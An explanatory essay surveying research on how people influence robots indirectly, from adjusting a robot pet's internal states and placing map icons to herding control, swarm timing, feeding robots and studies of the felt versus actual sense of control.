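Pleo, a robotic pet shaped like a baby dinosaur, has internal states, such as hunger and happiness, that affect what it does. *Externalising moods and psychological states in a cloud based system* (Larriba, Raya and colleagues, 2016) describes its use with children at a hospital in Barcelona, where a coordinator runs the therapy sessions. In earlier workshops, staff could not tell why a Pleo was in a bad mood or acting strangely, and had to rely on their own experience to put it right. The engineers therefore built a Bluetooth link and a phone app that let the coordinator see and change Pleo's states.

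Larriba and colleagues distinguish four degrees of autonomy for Pleo. At the highest, Pleo acts on states that nobody can see, so people can only guess from its past behaviour what it will do. At the second, the coordinator can see the states. At the third, the coordinator can also change them, and Pleo performs the activity that goes with the new state. At the lowest, the coordinator operates Pleo's movements and has to be there the whole time. Larriba and colleagues thought the second and third degrees suited the hospital best.

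A coordinator who wants a child to look after Pleo could make the robot hungrier and let it show its hunger in its own way. In the model, this changes the state s but not the policy π. The coordinator has to know which activity goes with each state, but not how the motors produce that activity. The method is simple enough for children, who used it in an early prototype by turning a cube. Each face stood for a different change of state, and the cube's angle set the size of the change.

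The app could read and change Pleo's states, but Larriba and colleagues don't report how often Pleo then did what the coordinator wanted. Pleo can't react to a child's laughter or crying, so the coordinator has to notice and respond. The app also offers a list of direct orders for when changing a state is too slow or too vague.

### Bringing out a behaviour that nobody programmed

Pleo's designers wrote its activities in advance. Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, used a robot arm with motors that pull on tendons, and gave it neither a task nor a stock of movements. Its controller is a small neural network:

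yᵢ = tanh(κᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ)

Here xⱼ is a sensor reading, such as the tension in a tendon, yᵢ is the command to motor i, Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and κᵢ sets how strongly the motor responds. The connections all start at zero, so the arm stays in its central position. A learning rule then adjusts them a hundred times a second, based on how changes in the sensor readings tend to follow one another. The network learns to command movements that continue the pattern it has just sensed. Once κ rises above a critical value of about 1, small movements grow into a steady rhythm.

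The arm could settle into many different rhythms, depending on what it was attached to. When Der and Martius hung a weight from its tip, the arm swung the weight in circles. It shook a half-filled bottle lengthwise, the direction in which the sloshing water pushed back most strongly and consistently. It turned a wheel, and when it held a brush over a table, it wiped the table.

A person can therefore choose a behaviour by choosing an object, or by taking hold of the arm and moving it rhythmically, as in a handshake. They can also adjust κ, which roughly sets the size of the movements, or a time delay on some of the sensor readings, which sets the preferred frequency. The arm generates the movement itself, so the person does not need a model of the tendons, but they must first find out which object produces which movement.

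This is a convenient way to get a table wiped, but there may be no object that gets the arm to draw a square, because the arm and the object determine which movements are available. Der and Martius were studying what behaviour emerges when the controller has no goal, and they do not offer the method as a general solution to deliberate control.

### Marking a map and leaving the robot alone

Many users have a particular destination in mind. In Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, a person influences wheeled robots by placing icons on a map. A goal icon marks a destination, an arrow shows the general direction to take at a certain place, and a rejection icon marks a place to avoid. The robot combines the icons into one suggested direction, then weighs that against input from its distance sensors.

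The suggestion has a weight of 1.4. The seven sensors that point closest to the suggested direction also vote. A sensor that detects more than 65 inches of free space votes for its own direction, with a weight of up to 1. One that detects an object within 40 inches votes against its direction, more strongly the closer the object is. Suppose the icons point straight ahead, but the sensor facing that way and the next one to the right both detect an obstacle 20 inches away. The two nearest sensors on the left detect free space, and the others are neutral. With the weights that Crandall and Goodrich used, the robot heads about 23.5 degrees to the left. A separate check rules out any direction that would soon take the robot out of the space its sensors show to be clear.

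The person who placed the icons had to know that an icon is only a suggestion, but didn't have to know about the obstacle. A closed door keeps the household robot out of the study, whereas sensor votes might outweigh a rejection icon placed over the room.

Crandall and Goodrich wanted one person to be able to look after several robots, which means leaving each one alone for a while. They therefore considered how a robot's effectiveness changes the longer it goes without attention. A robot controlled by joystick can be very effective, but becomes almost ineffective when its operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot starts out less effective but stays at the same level indefinitely. A robot that follows icons on a map falls somewhere in between.

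Neglect tolerance is the time a robot stays effective without attention. If each robot works well alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can look after six robots, because they can attend to the other five while the first one works. If neglect tolerance falls to four minutes, they can look after only three. This assumes that the robots need help in turn. A person can manage fewer if they all get stuck at once.

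Distance, like neglect, can leave a robot to cope alone. A message to Mars and its reply can take around 45 minutes in total, so a robot there has to manage without help for that long even if its operator is always watching.

The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) pairs neglect tolerance with interaction efficiency, which describes how a robot's performance improves once a person returns to it. A highly autonomous robot loses little when people ignore it, but it also gains little when they return. The household robot can clean unattended all afternoon, and a user who stayed home to watch it could do little to improve its cleaning.

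### Letting the robot ask for help

In supervisory control, a person sets a robot's goals, watches its work and steps in at intervals. A person supervising many robots may find it hard to know which one needs attention. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) let the robot start some of the exchanges with its supervisor. Their robot might stop in front of a gap, send a camera image and ask whether it could drive through. If it got too hot, it would stop and ask what its temperature limit should be. After the person supplied the missing judgement or setting, the robot continued under its own safeguards.

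Eight volunteers each spent about an hour driving this robot around a cluttered laboratory with a handheld computer. When the robot asked about its temperature, they gave very different answers. One woman set the limit very high so that the robot would not bother her again, while another participant raised it slightly and expected the robot to ask again later. These answers would have made the robot behave quite differently in the same heat.

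People also grew tired of answering the robot's questions. One man got questions about the temperature, a narrow passage and the robot's speed in quick succession, and ignored the robot until it refused to move without a reply. The robot repeated its question about low power because the battery's voltage fluctuated during tight turns, and another participant compared the messages to spam. Fong and colleagues conclude that human help is a limited resource, which a robot can exhaust by asking too often.

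People who answer a robot's questions need to know why it is asking. In one study, a participant assumed that giving a new command would cancel the robot's earlier questions, and was confused when the robot still seemed to disobey him. Because the researchers prompted some questions with fake sensor readings and relied on interviews and observation instead of performance scores, their study is better evidence of how misunderstandings arise than of how often they occur.

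Driverless taxis use a similar arrangement on public roads. The standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, distinguishes remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers or brakes in real time, from remote assistance. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a car that has met a situation it can't manage, and the car keeps driving itself. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a communication link that let a remote operator learn the car's location and status and talk to any passengers.

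Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described its remote assistance, called "fleet response", in a 2024 company post. When a car can't determine which lanes a row of cones has closed, it can send a question to a staff member, who sees live images from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The staff member can answer the question, indicate that a lane is closed or propose a path. The car uses this advice along with its own sensor data, but still makes the driving decision.

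The staff member changes the information the car acts on. They need to understand the road and what their answer will lead the car to do, but not how it calculates its steering. Unlike the household robot, which can't take requests, this car can receive a proposal and reject it. That protects passengers from some bad advice, though the car can still accept advice that is wrong. Someone who is right about the road may also be unable to get the car to move.

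### Stating the goal in words

Staff who assist a self-driving taxi deal with a problem on a trip that somebody else requested. With other robots, people state the goal in ordinary language. In *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy*, Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2024) had 12 people talk to three robots in virtual reality. Each robot had its own copy of GPT-4, a language model. The designers gave the model descriptions of the actions a robot could perform, and the model chose among them to match what the person had said. In an earlier version, the model wrote instructions in a set format, but it sometimes departed from the format and the system could not use the result.

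Most participants arrived with fixed ideas about how to talk to robots and rarely tried to find out what these robots could understand. Those who explored this had more natural conversations. The others could influence the robots more than they realised, so in the model's terms, their subjective empowerment was lower than their objective empowerment.

A learned vision-language-action policy needs no list of actions. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written request into robot movements. The request and the images are both part of o, what the robot senses. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represents motor commands as text, so one network can produce them the same way it produces words. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. When asked to clean a kitchen, it generates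 a smaller step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the arm movements for that step.

Some robots take a goal in ordinary language and work out the steps and movements themselves. Engineers train these robots from examples instead of writing rules that connect words to movements, so neither the engineers nor the user can look up what a particular sentence will make the robot do. The user has to learn which requests work, and may find that rewording a failed request, or moving a plate to where the camera can see it, makes it work.

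Some feeding robots respond to a diner's nonverbal cues. In all these cases, the robot's designers have prepared it to treat something the person does as a sign of what they want. But a dog can get sheep into a pen even though the sheep have had no such preparation.

### Herding

Control engineers often use "indirect control" as another name for herding. A herder that they can command moves a target that they can't, and it does so only through the target's reactions to it. Let x be the target's position, y the herder's and g the goal. In a simple model, the target always moves directly away from the herder:

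ẋ = r(x − y)

The dot means rate of change, so ẋ is the target's velocity. The positive number r is the strength of its reaction, which may vary with the positions. The herder wants the target to move towards g, so it should stand on the far side of the target, in line with the goal:

y = x + k(x − g)

Here k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

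ẋ = −rk(x − g)

The target now heads straight for the goal, and its distance from the goal shrinks exponentially. The herder does not have to know r exactly. If r is never below 0.25 and k is 1.3, the distance at least halves about every 2.1 seconds.

This derivation assumes that the herder can reach the right position instantly. Philor, Nino and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Indirect Herding Control Through a Chain-of-Influence by Uncertain Intermediaries* and address a harder problem, in which the herder moves the target through a chain of intermediaries, each influencing the next. They work backwards from the goal, using the target's position to calculate where the last intermediary should be to push it the right way, then where the intermediary before that should be, and so on back to the herder. They prove that the target converges exponentially on the goal if the herder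 knows every agent's position and bounds on how strongly each one reacts.

Only the herder knows the goal, and one motive for this research is to let a herder conceal its influence. A longer chain demands more of the herder, because each agent has to move nimbly enough to correct the errors of those ahead. In a simulation with two intermediaries, the settings that correspond to k were 1.3 for the target, 2.7 and 4.8 for the intermediaries, and 7 for the herder.

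Philor and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and their proof depends on the strong assumption that r never falls below a fixed minimum. This means the agents react to the herder at any distance, and beyond a certain distance they move faster the farther away it is. Real sheep would probably ignore a distant dog.

Amy, Fallin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Triggered Indirect Herding Control of a Cooperative Agent*, use a more realistic reaction. Their target responds only when the herder is within range, and it notices the herder's position only at certain moments. Between these moments it continues in its last direction, at a constant speed v:

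ẋ = f(x) + v(xₖ − yₖ)/‖xₖ − yₖ‖

The positions xₖ and yₖ are those at the latest update, and the fraction is the direction from the herder to the target. The term f(x) is drift, any movement of the target that the herder does not cause. The target can go off course between updates, so Amy and colleagues calculate the longest time the herder can wait between them. Their theorem is meant to guarantee that the target ends up close to the goal if the herder keeps to this limit, knows both positions exactly and influences the target instantly.

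The theorem as stated is too general because it doesn't limit the drift relative to the push. A target that drifts away from the goal faster than the push speed v will escape however often the herder influences it. In the published simulation, the push speed was 1.5 and the drift could not exceed about 1.41, so the push was always slightly stronger. The guarantee seems to hold only under some condition of this kind.

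Amy and colleagues also report one outdoor run, in which a drone herded a four-legged robot moving at 0.25 metres per second to a chosen spot. The calculated maximum gap between updates was 0.028 seconds, and the actual gaps ranged from 0.015 to 0.025 seconds. Simulation results suggest that this limit is cautious, because the target stayed on course between updates and could probably have been updated less often. Still, anyone relying on this guarantee has to attend to the target dozens of times a second, whereas the household user attends to the robot once a day.

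A single herder cannot attend to several targets at once. In *Autonomous Herding of Uncontrolled Uncertain Agents*, Licitra (2017) has the herder chase one target at a time while the others move away. Suppose a target's distance from its goal halves every 10 seconds while the herder chases it and doubles every 60 seconds while it doesn't. If the herder divides each minute equally among four targets, each target ends the minute at about 0.6 times its starting distance. With seven targets, the gains and losses cancel out, and with eight, the targets end each minute farther from their goals.

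Licitra derives conditions on how long the herder must spend on each target and how long it may leave that target alone, and proves that every target reaches its goal if these conditions are met. If the herder doesn't know how the targets react, it can learn this during the chase, but the proof then guarantees only that they end up near their goals. In one experiment, the herder brought each target to within half a metre of its goal.

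Herders can also steer a group without chasing each target in turn. In *Planar Herding of Multiple Evaders with a Single Herder*, Singh and Chakraborty (2025) have the herder circle or spiral around the whole group. They assume that the herder repels each target with a force that falls with the square of the distance. With suitable settings, all the targets end up moving around the goal in a loop that the designer can make as small as they like. In *Controlling Noncooperative Herds with Robotic Herders*, Pierson and Schwager (2018) keep several herders in formation around the herd, so that herd and herders together move like a simple vehicle that engineers know how to steer. They proved that this works for a herd of one, and tested larger herds in simulations and experiments.

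For very large herds, *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) treats the targets as a density spread over the ground, like a fluid. The method calculates how the density should move, then where a few herders should go to move it that way. The herders don't need a plan for each target, and they succeed when the bulk of the targets reaches the right region.

Herding requires less cooperation than any of the other methods, but far more knowledge of how the target reacts. In most of these proofs, the herder also knows where the targets are at every moment. The household user knows less about how the robot reacts and where it is, and compensates with doors and walls.

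### Swarms and the value of waiting

Someone herding with a drone has to keep intervening, but a swarm of robots that coordinate among themselves can do worse if its operator intervenes too often. A swarm that does better when its operator waits a while between commands is said to show neglect benevolence.

Suppose three robots stand in a row and an operator tells them to go north. Each can misread the compass, so the first heads 30 degrees west of north, the middle one 60 degrees east, and the third due north. Every two seconds, each robot adopts the average of its own heading and those of its immediate neighbours. The widest difference between their headings falls from 90 degrees to 20, then 7.5, then less than 4. After six seconds they are moving together, roughly 17 degrees east of north. If the operator gives a new command after two seconds, each robot interprets the compass again, and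 the errors return before the robots have finished averaging them out. By waiting, the operator can see that the group is veering east and correct it once.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 participants steer a simulated swarm of this kind, made up of 40 robots. The task was to find 40 hidden targets in a 100-by-100-metre square, and a target counted only if at least six robots detected it together. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or make them keep a suitable distance from one another. Each participant did the task with no communication delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions.

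| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.81 | 0.084 | 19.86 |
| Delay | 17.76 | 0.111 | 16.71 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 0.116 | 18.86 |

The figures are averages, and higher connectivity means that the robots formed a more tightly linked network. The delay forced people to wait for the results of a command, so they gave fewer commands and the swarm held together better. But people also found significantly fewer targets than without a delay. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ significantly from the number without a delay. The experiment therefore supports the claim that waiting steadies a swarm, but it doesn't show that waiting improved the search, because the delay also left people with outdated information.

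Delaying a command can help a swarm reach its goal sooner, even when the robots make no errors. Suppose a swarm has to narrow the gap between its two groups from 10 metres to 1. Under the current command, the gap is 10e⁻ᵗ metres after t seconds. The operator also wants to give another command, under which the gap would shrink at a tenth of that rate. If the operator gives it immediately, narrowing the gap takes about 23 seconds. If the operator waits two seconds, the gap has already fallen to 1.35 metres and needs about three more seconds, or about five in total.

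*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that neglect benevolence occurs in a class of systems described by linear equations, and gives an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. Operators can't easily calculate this moment themselves, but *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to get close to it, and that showing them how closely the robots agree helps.

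A swarm can have both a limit on how long its operator can leave it alone (neglect tolerance) and a reason for the operator to wait before intervening again (neglect benevolence). The operator then has to intervene after the robots have settled but before they have gone too far in the wrong direction.

In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a robot swarm that looks for the best of several sites the way honeybees choose a nest. The robots explore, return to a central hub, advertise what they found and gradually agree on a site. With 50 robots and six sites, the swarm picked the best site 65% of the time, but with 48 sites only 39% of the time, so a person who knew the area could be a real help.

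The operator of this swarm places beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracts most of the exploring robots that come near it. A strong one also sends robots out from the hub and makes them ignore sites elsewhere. Ashcraft and colleagues simulated an operator who had false information and insisted on a poor site. This operator could make the swarm choose any site with strong beacons, but the swarm chose the best site more often, despite the operator, when the beacons were weak.

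They also surrounded the best site with traps that the operator didn't know about. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones. An operator with strong beacons easily passes the different-goal test, because the swarm goes wherever the operator points. But if the operator wants the best site and is wrong about where it is or what lies in the way, the extra influence makes them less likely to get it.

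## Do users have control, or only feel that they do?

An operator whose strong beacons pull a swarm towards a poor site may feel firmly in control. A sense of control is a person's experience of being in control, and it can be mistaken in either direction. If the household user lays a floor marker only on Mondays, when the robot is already scheduled to go to the kitchen first, they may feel that they sent it there although the marker did nothing. Another user's marker might work well, but after two failed runs they may conclude that the robot ignores it.

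To measure control, researchers have to observe whether outcomes change with the user's interventions and goals, whereas they can only measure the feeling of control by asking the user or finding some sign of it.

### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure how much control users feel they have is a questionnaire. But Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

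Researchers can use intentional binding to study the feeling of control without asking people about it. A person watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and presses a key whenever they like. A tone follows a quarter of a second later. In some trials, the person reports where the hand was when they pressed the key, and in others, where it was when they heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials in which the key makes no sound or the tone comes by itself. When people cause the tone voluntarily, the press seems to come later and the tone earlier. If the press shifts by 15 milliseconds and the tone by 45, for example, a gap of 250 milliseconds seems like 190.

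In 2012, Berberian and colleagues used a version of this method in a flight simulator. Participants changed an aircraft's course to avoid a conflict, then estimated the time between pressing the button that engaged the new course and seeing that it had worked. The more of the procedure the simulator automated, the longer the gap seemed, which suggests a weaker sense of control.

Intentional binding is a noisy measure, so researchers need many trials, and its results do not always match what people say about their control. It also works best with single events that follow an action almost immediately, so it would be of little use for a robot that reaches the kitchen hours after somebody shut a door.

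Other experiments show how far people's feeling of control can differ from their actual control. Wen and colleagues describe one in which people felt some control over another person's movements because they had heard instructions describing those movements just before they happened. Conversely, people feel less control over an event when another person or a robot is present, even if they still control it completely.

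A computer game is a less clear-cut case. Players had to move a dot to a goal, but the dot responded late, which made the game very difficult. In one version, the computer ignored the players' mistaken commands. Players felt more in control in this version than when the computer carried out every command. A later experiment found the same effect in players who knew the computer was helping them.

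Players' feeling of control was not necessarily an illusion, even though the computer obeyed fewer of their commands. They reached the goal more often, which counts towards control on Shepherd's measure. They had less control over each movement of the dot but arguably more over where it ended up, since they still had to supply the correct commands.

### Robots that respond to natural cues

Designers of assistive robots have a practical reason to care whether users feel in control. Someone who can't lift a fork may want a robot to feed them without a command for every bite, but still want to feel in control of the meal. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) propose implicit control as a solution, in which an autonomous robot adjusts to a user's natural cues instead of explicit input. They examine two feeding robots that work this way, both of which some of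 the researchers had helped develop.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot that times bites. The diner wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that rests against the throat. A neural network uses one second of head movement, chewing and speech to predict how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot moves towards the mouth if the prediction is at or below a threshold, and otherwise stops. If the prediction is five seconds, for example, the robot advances when the threshold is six seconds but waits when it is four. Diners can therefore make the robot more or less assertive by changing the threshold.

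To train the network, Padmanabha and colleagues recorded 14 people without motor impairments. Six moved the robot themselves by holding down a button. A hidden researcher held the button for the other eight, who believed the robot was autonomous. None of the eight reported suspecting otherwise, so people can be wrong about who is moving a robot in front of them.

The network's predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 for always guessing the average time. At the six-second threshold, its decisions to move or stop matched those of the people with the button 66.8% of the time. That is only modestly better than a robot that never moved, which would have matched about 60% of the time. A robot that always moved would have matched 39.6% of the time. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the network scored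 0.65. Padmanabha and colleagues add that many different timings may suit a diner, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake.

The researchers then tested the robot with 15 people aged 19 to 28, none of whom had motor impairments. Each participant sat in a wheelchair with straps that restricted their movement, and ate both alone and while talking to a researcher. The researchers compared the wearable system with a robot that came when the participant opened their mouth and one that delivered a bite every 45 seconds.

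When people ate alone, all 15 found the timing of the wearable and mouth-open methods appropriate, but only eight said the same of the fixed interval. During conversation, 13 approved of the wearable method's timing, 11 of the mouth-open method's, and 13 of the fixed interval, which diners could not change. People can therefore be satisfied with a robot's timing without having any influence over it.

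People felt more in control with the wearable system than with the fixed interval in both settings, so their ratings reflected a real difference in influence. Felt control did not differ significantly between the wearable and mouth-open methods, but the wearable system took less physical effort. Thirteen of the 15 people ranked the wearable system first overall.

Two people with motor impairments tried the wearable system in their own homes. A man with a spinal cord injury chose the least assertive setting, and a woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive. Both gave the highest possible rating for feeling in control when they ate alone. Because they tried no other method, their ratings can't show whether they would have felt less in control with a timer.

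In the earlier test, some diners opened their mouths as the food approached, and the system mistook this for a reason to stop. For the robot used in homes, Padmanabha and colleagues therefore made it complete its approach once it was within five centimetres of the mouth. This prevented unwanted stops, but diners could no longer delay the bite by chewing or talking within that distance.

The other robot uses a system called CRAFTT, which Tsakona and Demiris developed at Imperial College London. A camera records the person's small facial expressions, head movements and gaze. The system compares these with the person's usual state to estimate how comfortable they are, then adjusts how fast the robot approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. It also weighs comfort against speed and the physical strain of reaching the food. Twenty-six people with no motor impairments compared it with a version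 that didn't adapt, without knowing which was which.

### What the diners said

Gupta and colleagues sorted the participants' comments on both robots by theme. The table shows how many of the relevant comments fit each one.

| Theme | Bite-timing robot | Facial-cue robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reduced the effort of coordinating | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| People felt in control when the robot responded to them | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
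| The robot disturbed conversation least | 4 of 5 without impairments, 1 of 2 with | Not tested |
| The robot adapted to personal preferences | Not tested | 9 of 9 |

One diner liked the facial-cue robot because it was faster, and another liked it because it was slower. Gupta and colleagues report that the system settled on different movements for different people, which is some evidence that the diners actually influenced it.

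The robots also made mistakes. The bite-timing robot sometimes didn't detect that a person was still chewing, so that person had to watch it more carefully. Some bites came too early, and some people felt they had to sit unnaturally still. One diner felt the robot was "smothering me with food" when they wanted to talk.

A few people preferred opening their mouths because it gave the robot a clear signal. One explained that the wearable system required "coming up with something" to make it wait. Some users of the facial-cue robot preferred the version that didn't adapt because it was more consistent. Gupta and colleagues recommend implicit control mainly for tasks where repeated signals are a burden or the user's comfort is important, and where people can easily see how their behaviour affects the robot. They also suggest that designers can combine it with explicit controls, such as a safety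 override.

The fractions in the table are weaker evidence than they look. They leave out participants who said nothing relevant, and for felt control with the facial-cue robot, that was at least 11 of the 26. The interviewers asked users of the bite-timing robot when they felt in control, but asked users of the facial-cue robot only which version they would choose and why. One user of the facial-cue robot said it "respected my boundaries", which Gupta and colleagues count as evidence of a sense of control, but the remark might just as well express trust or comfort.

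A single annotator coded the comments for each robot, starting from themes the researchers expected to find. No second person coded the same comments independently, so there is no way to tell how much the totals depend on one person's judgement.

Only two of the 43 people in the two studies had motor impairments. The others could have fed themselves without the straps, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that such people may be less tolerant of a robot's errors. Someone who would otherwise need a caregiver might still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot. If so, feeling in control would be a worse guide to actual control among the people who need these robots most.

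### A cue is not always an attempt to control

A robot can respond accurately to a person without that person controlling it. A diner who keeps chewing because there is still food in their mouth affects the robot without trying to, as did the neighbour who closed doors to save on heating.

If the diner wanted to finish a story before the next bite, they could also pretend to chew. They would then be steering the robot, as the household user does with a door. Users of the bite-timing robot could do this because they had learned in practice trials that speaking, chewing and large head movements made it pause. Like the practised walker, they could have control without constantly exercising it.

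People had less information about how to influence the facial-cue robot. Nobody had told them that it would respond to their faces, and they may not have known what expressions they were making. One person still said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions". That person had some control over the robot if they could frown on purpose and reliably make it slow down. Merely slowing down whenever they were uncomfortable would accommodate them well without giving them control.

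Gupta and colleagues conclude that a rough intuition of how a robot responds may be enough for someone to feel in control. It may also be enough for actual control if the intuition is right about which cues affect the robot. A person can't discover that their intuition is wrong if the robot happens to do what they wanted.

### Who programs the robot?

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 how much control they would feel over four versions of a household robot. The participants watched a video of a robot doing housework and read descriptions of the four versions, but did not use any of them. One version was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was controlled remotely by a hired professional, and one was controlled remotely by the user.

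Participants answered six questions about control and related matters, such as predictability and responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues summarised the answers with a statistical model:

rating = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, and T is 1 if someone other than the user, including the manufacturer, programs or operates it. Otherwise, each is 0. The model predicts a rating of about 3.4 for the robot the user controls, 2.5 for the one the user teaches, 1.5 for the fully autonomous one and 1.4 for the one the professional controls. If a participant trusts the third party, the model adds 1.25, which raises the rating of the professional's robot to about 2.6.

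Autonomy therefore lowers the predicted rating by almost a point if the user is in charge of the program, but barely changes it if somebody else is involved. This fits indirect control well, because someone who teaches a robot changes its policy and then lets it act by itself. But 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale. The description of this robot also said that the user could take over with a controller, so participants may have been responding to that option as much as to the teaching.

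Participants wanted different amounts of control for different tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they tended to prefer the autonomous robot or the one they could teach. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they usually preferred to control the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. However, some gave the robot they would control a lower rank because they doubted they could control it well enough to get what they wanted.

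### Preferring to feel less in control

People who use a real robot may not want the version that makes them feel most in control. In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) invited 50 people aged 19 to 80 to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary home fitted out for experiments. Each person did each of four tasks twice with a mobile robot called Sunflower, once with the robot making the decisions and once making the decisions themselves.

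In one task, Sunflower either chose a time for a doctor's appointment or let the person choose. In another, it showed the next step for building a Lego figure either when it judged the person was ready or when the person asked. It also danced, either making up its own steps or copying the person's, and carried biscuits to the living room, either by itself once the person had loaded its tray or by following spoken directions such as "left" and "stop".

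People felt more in control of all four tasks when they made the decisions. For the appointment, 84% preferred this arrangement, as did 78% for the Lego figure and 48% for the dance. For the biscuits, 78% preferred to let the robot find its own way, although they felt less in control. Many participants said this was faster and took less effort. One passage of the published results reverses the preferences for this task, but the abstract and the detailed analysis both show that people preferred the autonomous version.

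The biscuit task resembles indirect control. People got the robot to go to the living room by loading the tray, without having to direct its turns. The detailed control they gave up was of little use to them, whereas the choice of an appointment affected their own plans. One man wanted the biscuits on a different table, which he could choose with spoken directions but not by loading the tray.

Chanseau and colleagues found no significant correlation between how critical people thought a task was and which version they preferred. In Yang's survey, by contrast, people wanted more control over riskier tasks. But the most that people in the Robot House risked was some broken biscuits, while the survey asked people to imagine a child with allergies.

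The experiment also relied on a researcher hidden in the bedroom. Sunflower steered itself around the house but could not recognise speech or gestures, so the researcher watched through cameras and controlled its messages, tray and dance movements. When participants felt that the robot was following their instructions, they were partly influencing the researcher. Their answers show how people feel about a robot that understands them, but do not show whether Sunflower could have understood them by itself.

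### When a driver stops feeling in control

In a partly automated car, drivers' sense of control may affect how much control they actually have. Wen and colleagues discuss cars that still need a driver to watch the road and intervene. Drivers who don't feel in control may pay less attention and intervene too late, even though the steering wheel and brake still work.

Some findings fit this concern. In one driving simulator study, people felt less in control when an assistance system corrected the steering, although it did so only when the car strayed from the road. In another study, people using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency. In a third, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road when the car reminded them to, but still failed to stop it from hitting an object in its way.

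None of these findings shows that losing the feeling of control caused the failure. Cruise control gives the driver's foot less to do, which might slow braking regardless of how much in control the driver feels. Wen and colleagues themselves suggest that drivers were less ready to move and needed time to switch tasks.

Automation can improve performance without greatly weakening users' sense of control. In an experiment with a remotely controlled construction machine, a system blended the operator's movements with an ideal path. Operators performed better than when they worked manually and felt almost as much in control. When the system helped them towards the goal without following their path, they felt much less in control. Yang and colleagues cite a robot-grasping study by Collier and colleagues in which more autonomy improved performance but reduced the sense of control.

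To judge how much control they have, people seem to rely both on whether they reach their goal and on whether the movements along the way match their own. The household user learns only whether the goal was reached, and not until the evening, so they might feel less in control than they are. A driver whose car closely follows each turn of the wheel, by contrast, may not notice how much of the steering the car is doing.

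### How to measure both

Most of these studies varied how much influence people had without measuring it. The Robot House experiment let people make more or fewer decisions, but did not test how reliably they could get different results. The feeding experiment included a timer that nobody could influence, but recorded only what people thought of its timing. Yang's participants had no robot to influence, and Gupta and colleagues analysed comments. The computer game came closer to measuring influence because it recorded both how well people did and how much control they felt. Padmanabha's comparison measured how well the network predicted the choices of the people who held the button, but it used old recordings, so the network's decisions could not affect what those people did next.

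A better experiment could give diners different goals and test whether the robot's behaviour followed them. Before each bite, an earpiece would tell the diner, at random, either to get the food within 15 seconds or to delay it for at least 45. The diner could chew, talk or move their head, but not give the robot an order.

At half of the meals, the robot would respond to these cues. At the others, it would replay the starts and stops from somebody else's meal, so its movements would look equally natural but the diner could not affect them. Participants would agree beforehand that the robot might sometimes ignore their cues, but would not know at which meals. After each meal, they would rate how much control they had felt over the timing. For safety, the robot would always stop short of the mouth and wait for an explicit signal to come closer. A bite would count as delivered when it reached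 that stopping point.

Suppose the responsive robot met the diners' goals 80% of the time and the replay met them 50% of the time. The diners' cues would then have raised their success rate by 30 percentage points. If their average rating of control fell from 6 out of 7 with the responsive robot to 2 with the replay, which ignored their cues, the ratings would be a fairly good guide to their influence. If it fell only to 5.5, the diners would have felt almost as much control when they had no influence, and designers could not use such ratings to check whether people had control.

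The experiment should also include ordinary meals without assigned goals. After each one, diners would watch a recording and mark the moments when they had wanted food. This would show how well the robot adapts to people who aren't trying to control it, and that kind of adaptation may be what many of them want most. Most participants should be people who need help with eating. Each should eat enough meals for the experiment to show whether the people who feel most in control are also the ones who can get the robot to wait.

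## When does the robot's own action defeat the user's control?

A diner who has learned that chewing makes a feeding robot wait can still lose that control. A software update might change how the robot reacts to chewing, or the fork might already be too close to stop. Indirect control requires a robot that reacts as the user expects, and enough time to try something else when it doesn't.

Users can lose control over different things. The household user has no control over the robot's individual movements, but doesn't need it to get the kitchen clean. If the robot pushes open the study door and uses up its battery in there, the user has lost control over the outcome. If it starts at four in the morning and doesn't stop when they press the off button, they have lost control over whether it runs. Users can keep some of this control without the rest. Someone who can only unplug the charging station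 decides whether the robot runs but not where it cleans, whereas a tenant whose landlord sets the schedule may still steer the robot with doors.

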